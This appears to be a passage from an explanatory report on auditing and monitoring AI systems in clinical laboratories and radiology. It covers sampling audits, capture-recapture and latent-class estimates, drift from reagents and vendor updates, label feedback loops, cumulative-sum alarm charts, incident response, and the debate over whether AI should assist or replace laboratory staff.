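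The laboratory must then weight the findings, because each audited result represents 2.4 results in the risky group (722 / 300) but 30 in the other group. If the audit finds six faulty results, all in the risky group, the laboratory would estimate about 14 missed faults and a sensitivity of 85%. Without weights, it would apply the audit's error rate of 1% (6 / 600) to all results and estimate 97 missed faults and a sensitivity of 45%.

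Oversampling improves the estimate slightly. In this example, the standard error falls only from about 17 missed faults to 14, because the estimate for the larger group remains uncertain. A single faulty result among the 300 sampled from that group would add 30 to the total. The main benefit of oversampling is that it gives staff more errors to learn from.

A study by Layfield and colleagues illustrates the difference between finding errors and estimating how many there are. Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction*, a guideline of the College of American Pathologists, list its results:

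| Cases that pathologists reviewed again | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Random 10% | 17 of 2,147 (0.8%) |
| Cases that a clinician or pathologist had doubts about | 5 of 70 (7.1%) |
| Skin specimens | 5 of 59 (8.5%) |
| Cases that an outside institution reviewed during treatment | 3 of 190 (1.6%) |

The reviews of doubtful cases and skin specimens found about ten times as many errors per case as the random review. If the 2,147 cases were a random tenth of the total, the whole caseload contained roughly 170 errors, but the three targeted reviews found only 13. A laboratory needs both kinds of review, and it should calculate its overall error rate from the random one.

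In the Chinese eye-screening study described earlier, Wang and colleagues audited an AI system by having ophthalmologists re-read about a tenth of the photographs that only the human graders had called diseased and about a twentieth of those that only the AI had. To account for the photographs not re-read, they counted each wrong label in the first group as about 11 and each one in the second as about 21, which gave an estimate of 8,933 wrong labels. Re-reading a random 600 of the photographs that both the graders and the AI had called healthy would have made the result much more informative. If none of the 600 had shown disease, Wang and colleagues could have concluded that the AI's sensitivity was very likely at least 86%.

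### When the auditor makes mistakes

An auditor can also be wrong, and when true errors are rare, the auditor's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose 0.2% of released results are faulty, and the auditor recognizes 70% of faulty results but also calls 1% of sound ones faulty. An audit of 600 results will include about one faulty result, but the auditor will report about seven, of which about six are sound. The apparent error rate is 1.14%, more than five times the true rate.

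If the laboratory knows how often the auditor errs, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (apparent rate − false alarm rate) / (auditor's sensitivity − false alarm rate).

In this example, the formula gives (1.14% − 1%) / (70% − 1%) = 0.2%. But if the laboratory assumes that the auditor's false alarm rate is 1.1% instead of 1%, the estimate falls to 0.06%. It is safer to investigate every result that the auditor flags as faulty, for example by taking a new sample. This removes most false alarms but does not find the faults that the auditor missed.

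The auditor should not see whether the AI flagged a result, and it helps to include some flagged results in the audit. If the audit contains only unflagged results, the auditor knows that the AI passed all of them. Dintzis and colleagues describe a study by Kuijpers and colleagues in which specialists re-diagnosed 218 cell specimens without knowing the first pathologist's diagnosis. They strongly disagreed with it in 28 cases (12.8%). Disagreement alone does not show who was wrong, but some of these patients had a later tissue sample, which supported the specialist in 95.5% of cases. The specialists reviewed only certain categories of specimen, so the 12.8% is not an error rate for the whole laboratory.

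Blinding does not help when the same evidence, such as a badly stained slide, misleads both the auditor and the AI. The auditor then needs a different kind of test, such as the special stains used in the Utrecht trial.

### Estimating the total from two checks

If two checks search the same results independently, a laboratory can use the overlap between the faults they find to estimate how many both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

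Suppose one check finds 40 faulty results and another finds 30, of which 24 are the same. The second check found 24 of the first check's 40, or 60%. If it also finds 60% of all faults, its 30 are 60% of the total, so there are 50 faults:

total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the checks found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, which leaves 4 that nobody has seen.

This estimate is too low if both checks tend to miss the same faults. Suppose that, besides the 50 fairly visible faults, there are 30 mix-ups between patients with similar results, which neither check can detect. The checks would still find 40 and 30 faults, with 24 in common, and the formula would still give 50. The true total would be 80, with 34 faults unseen, but the laboratory could not tell this from the three counts.

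Checks that target different faults make the estimate too high instead. If one mainly detects hemolysis and the other mainly detects mix-ups, they will have few faults in common even if together they miss hardly any. The method therefore works best with two checks that detect the same kinds of fault by different means, and it works poorly with an AI system and a person who looks at the same numbers.

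### Estimating accuracy without a perfect reference

Sometimes no check is good enough to serve as the reference standard. A latent-class model treats the truth as unknown and estimates it from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect checks. There must be enough checks to determine all the unknowns. Three checks leave seven: the share of faulty results, and a sensitivity and a specificity for each check. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers, which is just enough. Two checks would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

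Software starts with a guess for each unknown and uses the guesses to calculate how likely each result is to be faulty. It uses these probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing. Suppose it estimates that 1% of results are faulty, and that each of three checks finds 80% of the faulty results and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. A result flagged by only one check then has a 2% chance of being faulty. If two checks flag it, the chance is 77%, and if all three do, it is 99.8%.

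The simple version of the model assumes that the checks err independently. If an AI system and two technologists all miss the same mix-ups, the model will count those results as sound and overestimate the sensitivity of all three. Three checks leave no spare data to test the assumption. A fourth check would provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so the laboratory could see whether the model fits its data. Even a good fit would not rule out faults that all four checks miss.

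### Planted faults and proficiency tests

A laboratory can plant errors instead of waiting for rare ones to occur. For example, it can swap two patients' results in a copy of its data, or run a deliberately hemolyzed sample through the analyzer under a fictitious patient's name. Because staff know which results are faulty, they can measure how many the AI catches. If it catches 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 71 to 87%, much narrower than the 47 to 99% from the random audit. Staff can also use planted errors to measure how many the auditors miss.

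A test with planted faults measures the AI's performance only on the kinds of fault the laboratory plants, and the overall result depends on the proportion of each kind. Suppose an AI system catches 95% of hemolyzed samples and 40% of sample mix-ups. If the laboratory plants equal numbers of both, the AI will catch 67.5% of the planted faults. If 90% of real faults are hemolyzed samples and the rest are mix-ups, it will catch 89.5% of real faults. The laboratory should therefore report a separate figure for each kind of fault. Planted faults may also be easier to detect than real ones, and they can't be used to measure how often real faults occur. The laboratory still needs a random audit to estimate how many faulty results reach clinicians.

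In proficiency testing, an outside organization sends the same specimens or images to many laboratories and compares their answers. This can reveal an error that a laboratory cannot detect on its own, such as an analyzer that consistently reads too high. If the laboratory runs them through its usual process, the test covers the AI as well.

But such tests are usually small. If a program sends five specimens three times a year and the laboratory gets all 15 right, its true error rate could still be as high as 18%. The specimens also arrive correctly labelled and without earlier results from the same patient, so they do not test whether the AI can detect mix-ups. And if organizers take the most common answer as the correct one, and most of the laboratories use the same AI product, an error those laboratories share becomes the expected answer.

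### Audits in practice

Radiologists have more experience with monitoring AI than most laboratories, but even their methods are often informal. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed 16 radiologists in the US and Europe who had experience with AI or an interest in it. Most often, radiologists went back and compared the AI's output with the radiologist's report by hand. Some departments also asked users to record the AI's errors, but users did so inconsistently because it added to their work. In an earlier survey that Chow and colleagues cite, 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with those of radiologists.

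Comparing AI output with radiologists' reports works only as long as radiologists still report every image. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss what would happen in the UK if AI reported normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. They propose that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal, and they consider adverse event reports probably insufficient. A laboratory could audit a random selection of its released results in the same way, though the paper does not say how many X-rays radiologists should re-read. The audit would also keep normal images in front of radiologists, who Nash and colleagues worry may lose their sense of what is normal if they see only abnormal ones.

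Random re-reading is already routine for some human readers. In the Chinese eye-screening program, a second grader re-read a random 15% of the photographs that the first grader had called healthy.

The 2026 guideline by Dintzis and colleagues gives pathologists a framework for such reviews but no specific rules for AI. Its panel looked for evidence on whether AI changes the rate of diagnostic errors, but none of the six statements that the College of American Pathologists published mentions AI. According to the commentary *CAP Publishes New Guidance on Measuring, Managing A.P. Errors* (2026), the guideline article describes AI as a possible aid to review, for example in finding missed lesions. The panel excluded studies that were mainly about clinical pathology, which includes most blood and urine tests, so the guideline is more useful for auditing an AI system that reads tissue slides than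 one that releases potassium results.

Its two main recommendations are that pathologists set up procedures for reviewing cases and do the reviews early enough to benefit the patient. The College of American Pathologists adds in its teaching material that the ideal reviewer is independent, has at least as much expertise as the first pathologist and reviews the case before the diagnosis is final. An audit of results that software has already released cannot meet the last condition. But if staff audit the day's sample within hours, they can still correct a faulty potassium result before a doctor acts on it, or at least before the next dose of a drug.

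## What goes wrong after an AI system is installed, and how is it detected?

An AI system can get worse after a laboratory installs it, even if the software stays the same, because the reagents, analyzers, patients and other computer systems around it change. Drift is a change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to the correct answer, that alters the system's performance.

### New reagents, analyzers and patients

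A new reagent can cause an AI system to misidentify cells. In a conversation recorded by the College of American Pathologists, Richard Davis describes an infant whose blood count showed no neutrophils, the most common white cells. This can be a sign of leukemia or bone-marrow failure, but the next morning the count was normal. The formula of the laboratory's blood-smear stain had recently changed, and the AI in the analyzer had misclassified neutrophils as eosinophils, which are also white cells with granules. The error did not affect the total number of white cells, so a check on that total would have missed it. A check on the average share of eosinophils across patients, normally a few percent, could have caught it if the stain had the same effect on other patients' smears.

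Replacing or recalibrating an analyzer can have a similar effect. Two methods of measuring the same substance may give slightly different values. Li and Plebani (2026) warn in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* that a model trained on results from one method may do worse on results from the other, even if the test name and unit are identical.

A changed patient mix can increase the number of errors a model makes without changing its sensitivity or specificity. In the laboratory with 10,000 results a day, the AI catches 80% of faulty results and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. If the laboratory takes on several clinics that handle samples badly, and faulty results rise from 100 to 200 a day, the AI will miss 40 a day instead of 20.

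Sometimes new data resemble the data a model was trained on but mean something different. Sugar in the urine together with normal blood sugar used to be unusual, so a model might have learned to flag the combination as a possible sample mix-up. Doctors now often prescribe a class of diabetes drugs that makes the kidneys excrete sugar. The same combination may mean the patient takes one of these drugs, and the model will keep raising false alerts until somebody retrains it.

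### How measurement bias affects a model

Every analyzer has some bias, and laboratories accept a small amount for each test. A model that combines several tests also combines their biases. In *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction* (2025), Yesil, Talli and colleagues tested how this affected the sepsis model mentioned earlier, which used the blood count and the sedimentation rate, a measure of inflammation. They shifted these measurements in 26 combinations, by amounts a laboratory might tolerate. The table shows some of the resulting AUCs.

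| Bias | AUC |
|---|---|
| White cells 5.1% too low | 90.4% |
| Platelets 6.7% too low | 89.8% |
| Sedimentation rate 31.6% too high | 89.5% |
| Worst combination | 87.8% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the data set was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the worst combination ran from 75.9% to 96.6%. The study therefore shows that these biases did not ruin the model, but it could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

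The AUC is also a poor measure of this kind of damage because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the earlier example, suspicion scores averaged 0 for sound results and 3 for faulty ones, and the software held every result that scored above 1.5. A bias that lowered every score by 0.5 would leave the AUC at 98.3%, but the software would release 15.9% of faulty results instead of 6.7%. A laboratory that tests a model for sensitivity to bias should therefore count false releases and false holds at the threshold it uses in routine work.

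### Wrong units, renamed fields and vendor updates

Laboratory computer systems pass results to one another in labelled fields, and an AI system cannot check whether a field still contains the same measurement as it did during training. For example, some laboratories report urea, and others report only the nitrogen in it, which weighs a little less than half as much. If an interface starts putting urea nitrogen into the urea field, a value of 30 mg/dL becomes 14. Many of the new values will still look plausible, so a check that only rejects impossible values will miss them. A check on the daily average will catch the fault at once, because the average will fall by more than half overnight.

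A renamed field can also stop an AI system from running at all. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic's radiology department monitors 17 algorithms it developed. One maps nerve fibers in brain scans. Its weekly number of runs fell to zero because somebody had changed the description of the scans, and the software that forwards images no longer recognized them. Another algorithm stopped after a change in the technical architecture. Such failures are safer than wrong answers, but they can let errors through if staff assume that the AI is still checking every sample.

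A vendor update can change a system's answers without changing the product's name. According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, vendors may change a language model's architecture, training or safety mechanisms, so the same prompt can produce a different comment. Besides the model, Li and Plebani list the data-preparation code, the thresholds, the interfaces and the other software the system depends on as parts that matter. They recommend locking the version of each release and recording the data and software behind it. If the laboratory also stores the version number with every result, it can later find all the results that a faulty version handled.

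### Retraining on labels that the AI influenced

Retraining can correct drift, but it needs correct labels. If staff saw the AI's answers before recording their own, the new labels will contain some of the AI's mistakes. According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad's summary, P. L. Day, Wieczorek and colleagues (2026) discovered this label feedback loop in an AI system in clinical use. Human classifications made under the AI's influence entered the retraining data and affected how well the updated model seemed to perform.

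Testing a model against answers from staff who saw its output can understate its error rate. Suppose a model misclassifies 500 of 10,000 cases, and staff correct 200 of these errors but accept the other 300. The accepted errors then count as correct answers, so the measured error rate is 2% instead of 5%.

| | Disagrees with the labels | Apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 cases | 98% | 95% |
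| New model without errors | 300 cases | 97% | 100% |

The laboratory would keep the old model and reject a perfect one. The more staff had trusted the old model, the more likely the laboratory would be to reject a new one. Retraining on these labels would teach the next model to repeat the 300 errors that staff had accepted.

To break the loop, people have to label some cases without seeing the AI's answer. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad suggest that laboratories may need such independent data sets to evaluate later versions. The sets can be small relative to the training data, but the laboratory should draw the cases at random and keep them out of training.

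A successful AI system can also appear to get worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors can prevent by giving fluids and drugs in time. Suppose the model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk, and treatment prevents half of the 60 expected cases. Only 30 occur, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. Retraining it on these outcomes would lower its risk estimates for similar patients, and doctors who relied on the new version might treat them too late.

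### Why one software fault can affect every sample

Suppose ten technologists equally share 10,000 results a day and one misunderstands a new rule. The mistake affects about 1,000 of those results, and a colleague who handles a similar sample differently may notice it. If software misapplies the same rule, the mistake affects all 10,000 results, and no colleague is handling similar samples differently to reveal it.

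A group's average error rate is also steadier than one person's. If the ten technologists' error rates vary independently, their average varies about a third as much as one person's rate (1/√10). A laboratory that replaces ten reviewers with one system loses this steadiness, even if the system makes fewer errors on an average day. Staff error rates are not fully independent, though, because staff share training, procedures and equipment.

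Between September 2 and October 12, 2021, the Immensa laboratory in Wolverhampton, England, reported about 39,000 infected people's COVID-19 tests as negative, or about 950 a day. The UK Health Security Agency's investigation (2022) found that the immediate cause was laboratory staff incorrectly setting the thresholds for positive and negative results. The error was discovered after people with positive rapid tests received negative results from the laboratory. This was a failure of laboratory control that didn't involve AI, but a wrong threshold in a trained model would cause repeated errors in the same way.

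Recalls show that AI devices fail after they reach the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. A recall can be a simple software correction, and the fault need not lie in the AI component, so the count is not an error rate for AI. Adverse-event reports are even less informative about the typical device, because a few products account for nearly all of them, according to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*.

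A software fault is at least easier to trace and correct than scattered human mistakes. Once the laboratory finds the fault, the records can show which results it affected, and one correction fixes the problem for every later sample.

### What a laboratory can monitor

No single measurement detects every kind of failure:

| Check | Detects well | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Wrong units, missing fields, a new patient mix | Familiar data with a new meaning |
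| Share of results flagged | Sudden changes in the data or the model | More missed faults offset by more false holds |
| Calibration | Probabilities that are too high or too low | Errors in cases that nobody checked |
| Staff overrides | Errors that staff recognize | Errors that staff share or have learned to accept |
| Audited errors | Faulty results among those released | Small or recent changes |

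Input checks give the earliest warning because they do not require anyone to know the correct answer. The laboratory can compare each day's averages, units, missing values and patient ages with those in the data it used to validate the system. Inputs can change without making the AI less accurate, so these checks can cause many needless investigations.

The share of results that the AI flags is just as easy to track, but it can stay constant while accuracy falls. The AI in the example flags 80 faulty and 198 sound results a day. If a reagent change made it flag 50 faulty and 228 sound results instead, it would still flag 278 a day, but it would miss 50 faulty results rather than 20.

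In this case, the staff who review the flags would find a fault in only 18% of the held results, down from 29%. A calibration check would also detect the change. If the AI's probabilities imply 560 faulty results among a week's flags and staff confirm 350, the probabilities are too high. But fewer confirmed faults could also mean that fewer faulty samples arrived, so the laboratory needs a random audit of released results to find out whether the AI is missing more faults.

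Audits are a direct but slow way to measure how many faulty results the AI misses. With 90 audited results a day, staff would find about 6 faulty ones a month if the AI missed 20 a day, and about 14 if it missed 50. They would need several weeks of audits to tell these two rates apart. Ideally, the laboratory would use the quick checks to decide when to audit more.

Overrides are harder to interpret because they depend on the staff as well as the AI. They may rise because the AI has become worse or because a new colleague trusts it less, and they may fall because the AI has improved or because reviewers have stopped judging its output for themselves.

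Another option is to run two more models on the same data and track how often they disagree with the main one. Chow and colleagues describe this method, which Venugopal and colleagues proposed for radiology. It doesn't require confirmed diagnoses, but it will not detect a fault that causes all three models to make the same error.

### The cumulative-sum chart

The number of flags varies from day to day even if nothing has changed. In the example it averages 278 with a standard deviation of about 16, so one day with 294 flags means little. Ten such days in a row mean a lot. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations until they are too large to be a coincidence:

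S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k).

Here z(t) is the day's deviation in standard deviations, so 294 flags give (294 − 278) / 16 = 1. Subtracting the allowance k, usually 0.5, every day keeps ordinary variation from adding up. The sum starts at 0 and never goes below it, because a run of days with few flags would otherwise hide a later rise. The laboratory investigates when S reaches 5.

Suppose the daily average rises by 16 flags on day 1 and stays there. The counts might be:

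| Day | Flags | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 286 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 302 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 294 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 282 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 310 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| 6 | 298 | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 290 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 278 | 0.00 | 3.25 |
| 9 | 306 | 1.75 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 302 | 1.50 | 5.50 |

The alarm sounds on day 10, which is also the average delay for a rise of this size. None of the ten counts is unusual by itself. A simpler rule that triggers only when a single day exceeds 326 flags (three standard deviations above the average) would take about 44 days on average to detect the same change.

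The chart detects larger increases sooner. A rise of 32 flags a day takes about four days to detect, while a rise of 8 takes 38 days and a rise of 4 takes about 140. If nothing has changed, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 930 days. To detect a fall in flags, the laboratory needs a second chart with the sign of z reversed. With both charts running, it should expect a false alarm about once in 465 days.

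These figures assume that the days are independent and that 16 is the right standard deviation. Real counts usually vary more, partly because fewer outpatients come at weekends. If the true standard deviation is 30 and the laboratory uses 16, the chart for rises will give a false alarm about once a month. The laboratory should therefore estimate the normal variation from its own data, ideally during silent running, and compare each day's count with counts from the same day of the week.

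Some proposed alarm thresholds are much less sensitive. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) suggests investigating when the population stability index exceeds 0.1 and retraining when it exceeds 0.2. Software calculates this index by dividing cases into groups and adding up (p − q) × ln(p/q), where q is each group's old share of cases and p is its new share. If the share of flagged results doubled from 2.78% to 5.56%, the index would be only about 0.02, but the cumulative-sum chart would give an alarm on the first day. The index is better suited to inputs that spread over several large groups, such as patients' ages, than to rare events such as flags.

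### Monitoring in two radiology services

Much of the recent practical experience comes from radiology. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform at two hospital trusts of Britain's National Health Service. Software at each trust processed chest X-rays locally and sent only summary figures to a central dashboard. To simulate routine use, the investigators ran two commercial AI products on stored X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other. Several of the investigators work for the company that makes the platform.

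The input check turned each X-ray into a list of numbers and flagged X-rays whose numbers were unusual. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site, and the paper reports that 90% of those flagged had quality problems, such as poor positioning. This is limited evidence that the check works well, because the threshold was designed to mark nearly a tenth of the images as unusual whatever their quality, and the investigators had deliberately included many images with visible artifacts. They also did not report how many of the unflagged images had similar problems.

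The platform monitored the AI's outputs with a risk-adjusted cumulative-sum chart, which can help separate a changed model from a changed patient mix. For each patient, it estimates how likely the AI is to report a given finding in someone of that age and sex. It then compares how well the result fits those odds with how well it fits odds twice as high. If the expected probability is 10%, doubling the odds makes it 18.2%. A positive result then adds ln(18.2/10) = 0.60 to the sum, and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If the expected probability is 50%, a positive result adds only 0.29, because it is less surprising. An influx of older patients with hardened arteries will therefore not trigger an alarm merely because they have more findings.

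Over the study period, the charts gave alarms for four findings, including one product reporting too many masses in the middle of the chest. Neither vendor had updated its model. Each of the 40 findings had two charts, one for rises and one for falls, and each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so chance alone would produce about four alarms. The study had no known fault to detect, so it shows that a hospital can run such charts but not how reliably they detect drift.

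The platform also recorded how often readers accepted the AI's output. Four readers at each site judged 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement with the AI stayed about the same at the first site but rose at the second, from roughly 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. No individual reader crossed the control limits. The readers at the second site may have become too trusting, or may have learned when the AI was right. Luis and colleagues could not tell which without confirmed diagnoses.

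Only the agreement data survived from the second site. The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the investigators had extracted what they needed to analyze the inputs and outputs. A laboratory should keep its monitoring data much longer, because it may need them to find out when a fault began.

The program at the Mayo Clinic uses simpler statistics but has caught failures in daily use. Its algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. Automatic messages report crashes every day, and staff review run counts, failures and changes in the images every week. Software also alerts them to values that have not appeared before, such as a new scanner model. Before the department expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from the radiologists who were waiting for them.

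One of the department's algorithms outlines arteries in the neck and brain. It began to fail often, but each failure seemed different until an annual review examined them together. Most came from new scanners, which produced larger images with thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. The monthly failure rate had risen through much of 2024 while the running average stayed below 5%, so an alarm based on that average would have come late. Specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case when the algorithm failed and 19 minutes when it worked. The department stopped sending it the large images and began to develop a new model.

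A third case shows why staff should investigate a signal before blaming the software. Use of an algorithm that measures body composition suddenly jumped because one new user was mistakenly approving its results while looking for another algorithm's. Better instructions solved the problem.

Laboratories have an advantage over radiology in some tasks because a later test often confirms or refutes the AI's answer. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a model that uses the protein masses of a common bacterium to predict whether it resists an important group of antibiotics. A monitoring program compares each prediction with the result of the usual resistance test, which arrives later. The program raises an alert if the model detects fewer than 55% of resistant samples, if its specificity falls below 90%, or if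 it misses either of two other targets. The protocol calls for retraining the model every six months and after every alert.

Using confirmed results is a strength, but the targets are too strict as alarm limits because they match the performance the model had already shown. Even if nothing changes, chance alone will push the model below any one target about half the time. Automatic retraining is also risky because, if a badly calibrated instrument caused the alert, the model would learn from the faulty measurements.

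Laboratories can build on the control charts they already use for their analyzers. ADLM's *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026), a position paper from a professional association, argues that policymakers should base oversight of medical AI on the frameworks that already protect the quality of laboratory tests. The main obstacle may be staff time. The radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed named a lack of resources as one of the biggest difficulties, and vendors could not always tell them how to monitor a product.

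### What to do after an alarm

Some events should stop automatic release at once, without waiting for a chart. These include a mismatched unit, an unannounced version number, a confirmed false release that could have killed a patient, and a complete lack of flags. If results arrive evenly through the day, the AI in the example raises about 12 flags an hour, and the chance of an hour without any is about 1 in 100,000. A slow rise on a chart may justify only a larger audit at first. The laboratory should write these rules down in advance.

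After a serious alarm, the laboratory can proceed as follows:

1. **Stop.** Staff switch off automatic release for the affected tests and follow the laboratory's plan for working without the AI. They save the inputs, outputs and version numbers before any software deletes them.
2. **Find the cause.** Staff run a fixed set of stored cases through the whole system, including its interfaces. If a trained model now gives different answers to the same cases, the software or an interface has changed. If the answers are the same, the cause is more likely to be a new reagent, a different patient mix or the way people use the system.
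3. **Revert or repair.** Going back to the previous version helps if an update caused the fault. It does not help if the reagent has changed, because the old version will misread the new reagent too.
4. **Review released results.** Staff estimate when the fault began and look for wrong results that have already gone out.
5. **Revalidate.** The laboratory tests the corrected system before it releases anything unseen again.

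The fourth step is often the most laborious. A cumulative-sum chart gives a rough date for the start of the change, which probably began soon after S was last at zero. In the example, that was day 1, so staff should go back at least that far, and preferably a few days further. The laboratory released about 97,000 results in those ten days, too many to review by hand, but staff can run the stored data through the corrected system and check the results it would have held. They should start with results a doctor may still act on, such as a high potassium value or a blood group. Checking a random sample of the remaining results would show whether the corrected system has missed any.

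Revalidation should cover old cases as well as new ones. Retraining can make a model forget patterns it used to recognize, which Al-Horani and Tadesse call catastrophic forgetting. A model retrained on samples with a new stain might do well on them but no longer recognize a rare leukemia cell. In the study of antibiotic resistance, a new version goes into use only if its AUC on recent data at least equals the current version's. This is a sensible minimum, but it would not reveal a loss on rare cases or a shifted threshold. The laboratory should also compare false releases and false holds at the working threshold, and then run the new version silently for a time.

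Many changes are planned, so the laboratory can often do this work before anything goes wrong. When a new reagent lot arrives, for example, staff can measure the same samples with both lots and compare the AI's decisions as well as the measured values. If 500 samples give nearly identical potassium values but the AI holds 14 with the old lot and 40 with the new one, the laboratory should adjust or retrain the model before switching lots.

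## Should AI assist laboratory staff or replace them?

Most professional bodies want AI to assist laboratory staff, but they mean different things by "assist". Some want a person to make the decision in each case. Others want a person to be accountable for the system, which a laboratory could arrange even if software released most results without human review.

### The case for assistance

The usual argument has four premises:

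1. AI makes errors.
2. Staff catch errors that the AI misses.
3. Staff know the specimen, the method and the patient's context.
4. Someone must answer for the result.

It concludes that AI should advise and a person should decide.

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) came close to this view in a September 2026 letter to US regulators about the future of laboratory law. According to CAP's summary of the letter, *CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026), AI can assist pathologists but cannot provide a medical diagnosis or be responsible for decisions in patient care. The European authors Lippi and Plebani want people to keep reviewing AI's classifications of cells.

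ECRI, a patient-safety organization, ranked AI in diagnosis first on its list of safety concerns for 2026. It advised clinicians to use AI to support their expertise, not replace it (quoted in TechTarget's *ECRI*, 2026). That advice was for clinicians who make diagnoses, so it does not settle whether software may release a sodium result.

In February 2026, the Association for Diagnostics and Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) called for continuous monitoring and oversight in proportion to risk in *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*. The statement does not cover generative AI, including comments drafted by language models. In its July report, ADLM said that people should remain accountable whatever the degree of automation, and that each organization should name those responsible for introducing AI, monitoring it and dealing with incidents. In September,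 ADLM (2026) recommended that AI tools meet the same standards of expertise, validation and monitoring as traditional laboratory tests. Those standards leave room for release without human review, since laboratories already use autoverification for traditional tests.

These bodies have an interest in the answer. CAP represents pathologists, whose work AI might take over. When ADLM (2026) announced the February statement, its president urged the government to consult laboratory professionals when writing rules for AI. The bodies' members know the work better than most regulators do, but their positions are not independent evidence that human review makes results safer.

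### The case for letting AI work alone

Laboratories have long let software release results that nobody has read. If software that follows simple written rules may do this, a trained model that makes fewer errors should be allowed to as well. Human review can also lower accuracy. It did so in Farrell's experiment on mix-ups and, on average, in those experiments combined by Vaccaro and colleagues where AI alone did better than people alone.

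Staff are also scarce. ECRI's list of safety concerns includes persistent workforce shortages as well as AI. When technologists reread sound results, they have less time to examine suspicious ones.

Autoverification software applies rules to decide only whether an analyzer's measurement, such as a potassium level, is reliable enough to release, whereas an AI that labels a slide benign produces the result itself. A long record of safe autoverification therefore supports letting a better model decide which measurements to release, but it is little evidence for letting AI make a diagnosis.

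British radiologists are debating whether AI should report normal chest X-rays alone, which would give radiologists more time for the abnormal ones. One difficulty is the loss of practice that worries Nash and colleagues. Another is that a missed tumor is harder to put right than most faulty sodium results, because the tumor may grow for months before anyone takes another X-ray.

### Do the premises support the conclusion?

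AI makes errors, but so do people, and people who review its results can introduce more. Arguing that AI should assist staff rather than replace them therefore requires comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a human reviewer.

Staff catch some errors that AI misses, but they also introduce errors. Whether they catch more than they introduce depends on the task, and they do worst when the AI is more accurate than they are. *Who's really in the loop?*, a Lancet paper, goes further and calls human oversight of medical AI more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection. One reason it gives is that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning the output. A technologist who approves 500 results an hour works under such a constraint, with about seven seconds for each result.

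The paper also argues that a single reviewer cannot detect some harms to particular groups of patients, which is plausible for laboratories. Suppose a model misses 10% of abnormal proteins in one group of patients and 20% in another. A reviewer who sees one sample at a time has almost no chance of noticing the difference. An audit of 200 confirmed cases from each group would probably reveal it, so reviewing individual results cannot replace such an audit. But the paper's general conclusion is too sweeping, because reviewers clearly improved on the AI in some experiments, such as the one on bowel lesions.

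The case for staff knowledge is strongest when a result looks wrong. Laboratory professionals understand how specimen quality, collection methods, analyzers and reference intervals affect a result, as ADLM notes in its July report. At the Mayo Clinic, such knowledge helped trace false chloride readings to a common medicine after a physician asked about one of them. But a technologist who verifies results on a screen often sees the same numbers as the software, and request forms may not even include a diagnosis. Staff add most when they have time to investigate, which is a reason to give them only the suspicious results.

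Someone must also be responsible for the result, but that person need not have read it. A laboratory director is already responsible for results that automated rules release overnight. The director needs control over the system, including the power to set its thresholds and switch it off, as well as information from the vendor. CAP argues that laboratories cannot adequately validate or monitor an AI system if the vendor withholds essential information as proprietary. A technologist who spends all day approving results has little of this control, so it would be unfair to hold that person responsible for the system's errors.

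### Whom do people blame?

In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked participants to read about a hospital harming a patient, then rate how responsible the hospital was and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action. In the first experiment, with 299 people, participants blamed the hospital most when AI had acted alone, less when a doctor had worked with AI, and least when a doctor had acted alone.

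The second experiment, with 602 people, compared three ways a doctor and AI might work together. The table gives the average ratings. Higher numbers mean more blame or a greater likelihood of action.

| Who was involved | Hospital responsible | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a doctor reviews its output | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
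| Doctor combines own assessment with AI's | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

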